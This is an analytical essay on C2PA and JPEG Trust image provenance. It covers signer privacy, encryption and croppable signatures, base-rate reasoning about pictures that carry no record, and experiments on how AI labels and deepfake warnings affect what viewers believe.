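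Leaving out the name may not be enough to keep a signer anonymous. In another WITNESS scenario, a human rights group removes its identity from footage of a war zone but publishes other videos under its own name, using the same editing tool for both. Few people in the region use that tool, so a government can match its signature across the two sets of files and work out who filmed the war footage.

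Some experimental evidence supports this. *Privacy and security challenges of content provenance and authenticity systems* (McCollum, 2026) compares the WITNESS work with the study by Golaszewski and colleagues, who found that the versions of editing tools and the order of edits could link photographs to the same device, even when the device used a new certificate for each one.

Signing and checking also leave traces on other people's servers. A camera that requests a timestamp, or stores its record in an outside repository, may reveal its location and the time. A fact-checker who uploads a picture to an online validator gives the operator the whole file and an internet address. According to McCollum, the study found that even a validator on the user's own device contacted a server every minute during a session, revealing when and for how long the user worked. C2PA anticipated part of this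 in its *Initial Adoption Assessment*, which lists the tracking of viewers as a possible harm and rates it "high" on four of five scales.

McCollum suggests that expiring signatures may limit how far back anyone could build a reliable profile of a person. But this does little to protect the person's privacy, because names and coordinates remain readable after the signature on them stops validating.

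Governments could also make identification compulsory. WITNESS notes that, without any change to C2PA, a state could require journalists to register before their work can carry verified credentials. JPEG Trust would make such a rule easy to automate, because a government could write a Trust Profile that fails every picture without an identity assertion from a national registry, and a platform could check every upload against it.

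### What JPEG Trust can hide

ISO's draft says that people should control how much privacy their media has. One of the three tools it offers is redaction, which means removing an earlier assertion and declaring the removal. Redaction cannot change copies already in circulation.

The second tool is encryption. A photographer can encrypt an assertion, attach rules about who may read it and hide what type of information it contains. But nobody may encrypt hard bindings, because validators can't connect the record to the picture without them. Nobody may encrypt the list of edit actions either, because it describes changes to the content. ISO calls this a balance between privacy and trust.

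In the draft's worked example, Julie Smith could encrypt her name and coordinates, but the time of creation, the name of the app and the signing certificate would stay readable. Those details may be enough to identify someone who photographed a protest at a known time. The draft also describes encrypting assertions within a Trust Declaration, but this offers no protection in practice, because a Trust Declaration may contain only a hard binding and a "created" action, and neither can be encrypted.

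Encryption also leaves someone with a key, and a court or a police force can demand it. *Privacy for C2PA signers* (Paquin, 2026) describes a photographer of human rights abuses who wants to prove only an affiliation with a news agency. The agency does not want to be able to identify the photographer either, because a government could then compel it to. Paquin explores pseudonymous and anonymous signatures for such cases. A Trust Profile could accept these signatures if it checked only the agency affiliation, but the time and place of the picture might still identify the photographer if the agency had few photographers nearby.

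The third tool hides part of the image. An editor can encrypt a face, show a placeholder instead and add a manifest that links back to the record of the unprotected picture. In C2PA's example, the camera stores a thumbnail of the photograph in its record. An editor who hides the face but forgets the thumbnail could leave the face visible there. Anyone who later obtains the key could also restore the hidden region, so deleting the face permanently is safer for a source in real danger.

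### Cropping without trusting the editor

Cropping is the simplest way to delete a face at the edge of a picture, but it breaks the hard binding, so the editor has to sign a new manifest declaring the crop. A viewer without the original then has to trust that the editor made no other changes.

A croppable signature would remove that need. The camera divides the picture into small blocks and hashes each block together with its position and a random value. It combines these hashes into one overall hash and signs it. To crop the picture, an editor deletes the unwanted blocks and their random values but keeps their hashes. A validator hashes the remaining blocks, combines the results with the hashes of the deleted ones, and compares the overall hash with the one the camera signed. If the editor has retouched any remaining block, the check fails.

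The editor needs no signing key and can stay anonymous. The random values protect what the editor removed. Without them, someone could guess the contents of a missing block, hash the guess and see whether it matched.

The extra data is manageable. A photograph of 6,000 by 4,000 pixels has 93,750 blocks of 16 by 16 pixels, and at 32 bytes each their hashes would take up 3 megabytes. Arranging the hashes in a tree makes the list much shorter, because one hash can stand for a large group of missing blocks.

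A platform would still break the signature by re-encoding the picture, and a genuine crop can mislead by leaving out context that explains the scene. JPEG Trust would also need a new kind of hard binding to use the method, because a validator cannot recompute the standard's current hashes once part of the picture is missing.

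## What does a missing record mean, and do labels change belief?

The problems described so far concern signed pictures. Most pictures were never signed, but a validator still has to report something about them.

### Pictures that nobody signed

Leica's M11-P became the first consumer camera to attach C2PA records in October 2023, according to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026). Photographs from earlier consumer cameras therefore began without a record, as did almost everything in the world's picture archives. Newer devices have changed this only a little. In the blog post *C2PA only works if everything is signed* (summer 2026), Goedecke notes that Google's Pixel 10 is so far the only phone that signs photographs by default, and that iPhones do not sign them at all. Some people who could sign choose not to, for example because they film abuses and fear that the record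 would identify them.

Figures on adoption are scarce. Goedecke cites FotoForensics, a site where people upload pictures for forensic analysis. Of the 900,000 images it processes in a year, about 600 are signed, or less than 0.1%, and nearly all of those come from AI generators. The sample is skewed because people submit pictures they already doubt, and many of those pictures have passed through a platform that strips records. Neal Krawetz, who runs the site, is also a prominent critic of C2PA. Still, the true share of signed camera photographs would be tiny unless it were many times higher than in this sample.

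### Two readings of a missing record

In the Trust Indicators annex of ISO's draft, a file without manifests produces an empty list. A note calls this "a valid state" but also counts the absence as a Trust Indicator. Each profile's author decides what the absence means, so a museum could ignore it while a news agency could reject the picture.

The annex on threats is harsher, stating that media stripped by an application "should be considered not trustworthy". The draft's introduction similarly warns that where creators need or want to declare their edits, a missing declaration may point to an untrustworthy file or an attempt to hide manipulation.

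The first position is better, because nobody can apply the second by examining the file. A validator finds the same empty list whether a platform deleted the record or the camera never made one. To follow the second position, users would have to know which applications had handled the picture, or else distrust every unsigned picture they see. A deletion can sometimes be detected, because the draft recommends that signing software also leave a pointer to the record in the file's ordinary metadata, and a pointer without a record would reveal the deletion. But an application that deletes the record will often delete the pointer too.

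Neither passage is binding, because ISO treats both notes and this annex as informative, so the wording of reports will matter more. ISO's sample Trust Report for an unsigned picture first includes the statement "No Trust Manifests found in this media asset", which is accurate and neutral. It then describes the picture as "not compliant with this profile". This is also accurate, but a reader who doesn't know that the profile requires a record could easily take it to mean that the picture is suspect.

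Other rules need an extra outcome for unsigned files. The draft's resizing test can print that the picture "was resized or re-oriented" or that it "did not change size or orientation". A file without a record has no list of edits to search, so neither sentence is justified.

### Signing an old photograph

An archive can still sign a picture long after it was taken. For a digital photograph from 2005, for example, it can sign and timestamp a Trust Manifest that states what the archive knows about the picture. The draft suggests keeping this record outside the file so that the original stays unaltered.

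The archive cannot add a Trust Declaration, because the draft allows one only when a file is created. Every old digital photograph would therefore fail a profile that required a Trust Declaration, however reputable the archive. A scan of a paper print is a new file, so it can have one, but the declaration would record the time of the scan as the creation time.

The archive's signature proves who vouched for the file and, with the timestamp, that the file existed by a certain date. It provides no independent evidence about the file's history before then. If someone added a manipulated picture to the collection in 2015, the archive would sign it, and viewers would have little to rely on except their trust in the archive.

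Late signing is still worth doing because it makes any later alteration detectable and rules out AI generators developed after the signing as the file's source. Archives therefore have a reason to sign early, since a date from before convincing generators existed is much stronger evidence than a date from after.

### How much suspicion does a missing record justify?

How strongly a missing record suggests that a picture is synthetic depends on how many genuine pictures have records. Suppose that 100 of every 1,000 pictures are synthetic, and that none of these has a valid camera record. If cameras sign 2% of the 900 genuine pictures, 18 pictures have a record and the other 982 do not. Of those 982, 100 are synthetic, so a missing record raises the chance that a picture is synthetic only from 10% to about 10.2%.

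In general, if *f* is the share of synthetic pictures and *s* the share of genuine pictures with a record, the chance that a picture without one is synthetic is *f* / (*f* + (1 − *f*)(1 − *s*)). With *f* at 10%, this gives:

| Genuine pictures with a record | Chance that a picture without one is synthetic |
|---|---|
| 2% | 10.2% |
| 50% | 18% |
| 80% | 36% |
| 95% | 69% |
| 99% | 92% |

Synthetic pictures become the majority of pictures without a record only when about 89% of genuine pictures still have one when someone checks. If cameras signed 95% of genuine pictures and every record survived, a picture without a record would have about a 69% chance of being synthetic. If platforms stripped half of those records, the chance would fall to about 17%.

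Goedecke argues that C2PA will not be useful until every camera and phone signs by default and every social media company keeps the records. The arithmetic supports this for judging unsigned pictures. It also supports the point that marking only AI images does little to stop deliberate deception, because a forger can remove the mark and leave a picture that looks like any other unsigned one.

But the claim is too strong for pictures that have a record. In the example, a valid camera record means the picture is genuine, even if hardly anyone else signs. In a more realistic version, one in every 1,000 synthetic pictures gets a valid camera record, perhaps because someone photographed a screen or exploited a flaw like Nikon's. If 2% of genuine pictures are signed, about 0.6% of the pictures with camera records would be synthetic, compared with 10% of all pictures. Early adopters therefore gain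 something without waiting for everyone else.

*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* describes a C2PA record as evidence "when present and silent when absent". This is a good rule for now, and better than the draft's advice to distrust files whose records have been stripped. It would need revising only if nearly every camera signed its images and platforms kept the records.

### Accepting a label without discounting the message

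Even an accurate label protects viewers only if they notice it, accept what it says about the picture's origin, and then give less weight to the picture's message. Most experiments put the label directly in front of participants, so a small icon in a busy feed would probably have less effect than their results suggest.

People can believe a label and still be persuaded by the message. Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2025), in *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*, gave 1,601 Americans an AI-written argument for one of four policies, such as letting colleges pay student athletes. They told some participants that an expert AI model had written it, told others that a human expert had, and told the rest nothing about the author. Of those who saw the AI label, 94.6% believed it. The arguments raised support for the policies by an average of 9.7 points on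 a 100-point scale, and the AI label made no significant difference. Its estimated effect compared with no label was 0.1 points (95% confidence interval −1.7 to 2.0), so it is unlikely to have made the arguments much less persuasive.

This result carries over poorly to photographs, because a photograph is evidence of an event only if a camera was there, while an argument's soundness doesn't depend on who wrote it. The label also described the AI as an expert, which may have made the message more persuasive. Even for text, the findings vary. The survey *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024) describes an experiment in which people found arguments less persuasive under an AI label than under a human one. *Generative AI, Health Misinformation, and Medical Deepfakes* reports a similar effect for health messages, though strong arguments partly offset it.

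Deepfake confessions are a harder test, because a viewer who knows that a confession is fabricated has no reason to rely on it. *The continued influence of AI-generated deepfake videos despite transparency warnings* (Clark and Lewandowsky, 2026) reports three experiments with 175, 275 and 223 participants. In the first two, a fictional official appeared to admit taking a bribe. Some participants first read a warning that this particular video was a deepfake. A control group watched a version in which background noise covered the incriminating words.

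In the first experiment, the warned group rated the official's guilt at 0.87 on a scale from −3 to +3, compared with −0.40 in the control group, a large difference (*d* = 0.96). Of the 75 people warned, 52 accepted that the video was fake, but more than half of them still used its content to conclude that the official was guilty.

The second experiment added a real version of the video and a general warning that deepfakes exist. The table gives the share of participants who judged the official guilty because of the video:

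| Warning | Deepfake | Real video |
|---|---|---|
| None | 86.5% | 89.7% |
| General | 62.5% | 82.1% |
| Specific | 47.1% | 65.8% |

The share in the control group was 10.4%. The specific warning therefore helped, but about half of the deepfake's influence remained. The groups were small (34 to 48 people), and the scenario was fictional. Some participants may have answered as they would about a film, calling a character guilty even though they know the scene is staged. Clark and Lewandowsky acknowledge that they cannot rule this out.

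A deepfake can also damage someone without being believed. PsyPost describes research in which fact-checks made viewers less likely to think fabricated videos of politicians were real, but did nothing to repair the politicians' reputations. The damage had largely faded by the end of the week.

The best evidence in favour of labels comes from Wittenberg, Epstein and colleagues (2025), in *Labeling AI-generated media online*. In two experiments with 7,579 Americans in total, they showed each participant a post with a misleading AI image, with or without a label. Labels reduced belief in the post's claim by 0.21 standard deviations in the first experiment and 0.25 in the second. The effects are modest, but the large samples make them credible.

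The effect on belief depended on the label's wording. In the first experiment, "AI-generated" reduced belief by 0.14 standard deviations and "manipulated" by 0.27. In the second, a label with both a statement that AI had made the image and a warning that it could mislead people reduced belief by 0.34. The plain AI label had no significant effect on whether people said they would share the post. These results are awkward for JPEG Trust because its records contain information about how a picture was made, while the more effective labels add a judgement about harm. A Trust Profile could include such a judgement, but the profile's author would need evidence from outside the record.

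### Provenance panels and damaged records

*Examining the Impact of Provenance-Enabled Media on Trust and Accuracy Perceptions* (Feng, Ritchie and colleagues, 2023) reports the closest experiment to JPEG Trust. In it, 595 people in the US and UK rated nine images and videos in an imitation Twitter feed, then rated them again with C2PA-style panels that showed who had signed each item and how it had been edited.

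The panels helped most with composites, which combine several pictures to deceive. Agreement with the false claims about them fell by 0.8 to 0.9 points on a five-point scale. But when honest media had a damaged record, agreement with a true claim also fell, by 1.24 points when the panel marked the record "invalid" and by 0.45 points when it marked the record "incomplete".

Everyone saw the plain feed first, so some of these changes may come from looking a second time. In a comparison between groups, which avoids that problem, ratings of the same honest news picture fell 0.43 points further when its record was shown as incomplete than when it was shown as normal. This result is unflattering to C2PA, and it is more credible because two of the five researchers worked at Adobe, a leading C2PA backer.

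Participants had treated a fault in the record as a fault in the picture. Golaszewski and colleagues say that some of C2PA's supporters have encouraged this confusion, and that promotional material has overstated what the system can do, since it was not designed to determine authenticity. The mistake will be harmful if many re-encoded photographs keep their old records and so fail validation.

Feng and colleagues did not test pictures without a record, since every item in the second round had a panel. No one appears to have published a study that tested a Trust Report on users either. The other experiments used short labels and warnings, while a Trust Report can contain a dozen sentences, a score and the name of an unfamiliar profile. A useful first study would compare "no record found" with "not compliant with this profile" on the same genuine photograph.

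### What labels do to other pictures

The implied truth effect is the tendency to trust unlabelled items more once other items have labels, as if someone had checked them all. Some of this extra trust is reasonable. If platforms label a third of synthetic pictures, as they did in Indicator's first audit, the chance that an unlabelled picture is synthetic falls from 10% to 6.9% in the example above. But it is a mistake to extend that trust to the caption, because a genuine photograph can illustrate a false claim.

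In *That's another doom I haven't thought about*, Höltervennhoff, Ricker and colleagues (2025) found that people make this mistake. They asked 1,354 people in the US and EU to judge the claims in 24 social media posts, which paired true and false claims with AI-generated and human-made images. One group saw no labels, one saw correct labels on the AI images, and one saw labels that were wrong for a third of the posts.

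Labels made people slightly better at rejecting false claims with AI images, which they judged correctly 84.9% of the time with a label and 82.1% without. But people who saw labels were also more likely to believe false claims beside human-made photographs, and less likely to believe true claims with AI illustrations. Overall, they were marginally worse at telling true claims from false ones than people who saw no labels, but this difference was very small (*d* = 0.05) and barely significant. The safe conclusion is that labels changed which claims people misjudged without reducing errors overall.

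Participants kept relying on the labels even when many were wrong. An unlabelled fake is therefore likely to gain some credibility from the labels on other pictures, and a genuine photograph labelled as AI after a trivial edit is likely to lose some.

False warnings can do similar harm. In Clark and Lewandowsky's second experiment, telling people that the real confession was a deepfake cut the share who judged the official guilty from 89.7% to 65.8%. A false warning had little effect in their third experiment, which used a different video. Even the general warning made people who saw the real confession less sure that the official was guilty, although it did not convince them that the video was fake. Clark and Lewandowsky recommend avoiding general warnings.

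These results bear on the liar's dividend, the advantage people gain by dismissing genuine evidence against them as fake. A signed record can defeat this tactic when the audience trusts the signer. But records also make a new version of the tactic possible, because an official caught on an unsigned video can ask why it has no record. So little media is signed today that a missing record means almost nothing, but few viewers will do the calculation, and the official could quote ISO's line about untrustworthy media.

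Goedecke expects signing to help whistleblowers because it lets them answer the charge that AI made their pictures. That is true for those who can sign safely, but witnesses who leave their pictures unsigned to protect themselves would be easier to dismiss, and their evidence is often the most important.

### Newsrooms, courts and archives

Defenders of provenance can accept most of this and reply that the main users are professionals such as picture editors, not casual viewers. A picture editor is paid to check records, can call the photographer, and can insist on receiving the original file. If the editor catches a fake before publication, readers benefit without seeing a label.

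The base-rate example supports this reply. Signing only has to be nearly universal within a group of pictures that someone can identify. Suppose an agency signs 99% of its photographs and delivers them with their records intact, and 10% of the pictures offered to a newspaper under the agency's name are synthetic. A picture offered under that name without a record then has a 92% chance of being synthetic, even if nobody outside the agency signs anything. JPEG Trust suits this case well, because the newspaper can write a Trust Profile that requires a record for that agency's pictures but not for others.

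There is much less direct evidence. *The Birthmark Standard* (2026), which proposes a different system for pictures shared in public, recommends C2PA for newsroom editing, archives and legal evidence because it assumes that metadata survives there. It does not test this assumption, which failed in the newsroom whose software deleted records.

Professionals most need a trial that measures how many fakes editors, archivists or lawyers catch, and how many genuine files they wrongly reject, with and without records. Until someone runs one, the case for professional use rests more on sound reasoning about controlled workflows than on measured results.
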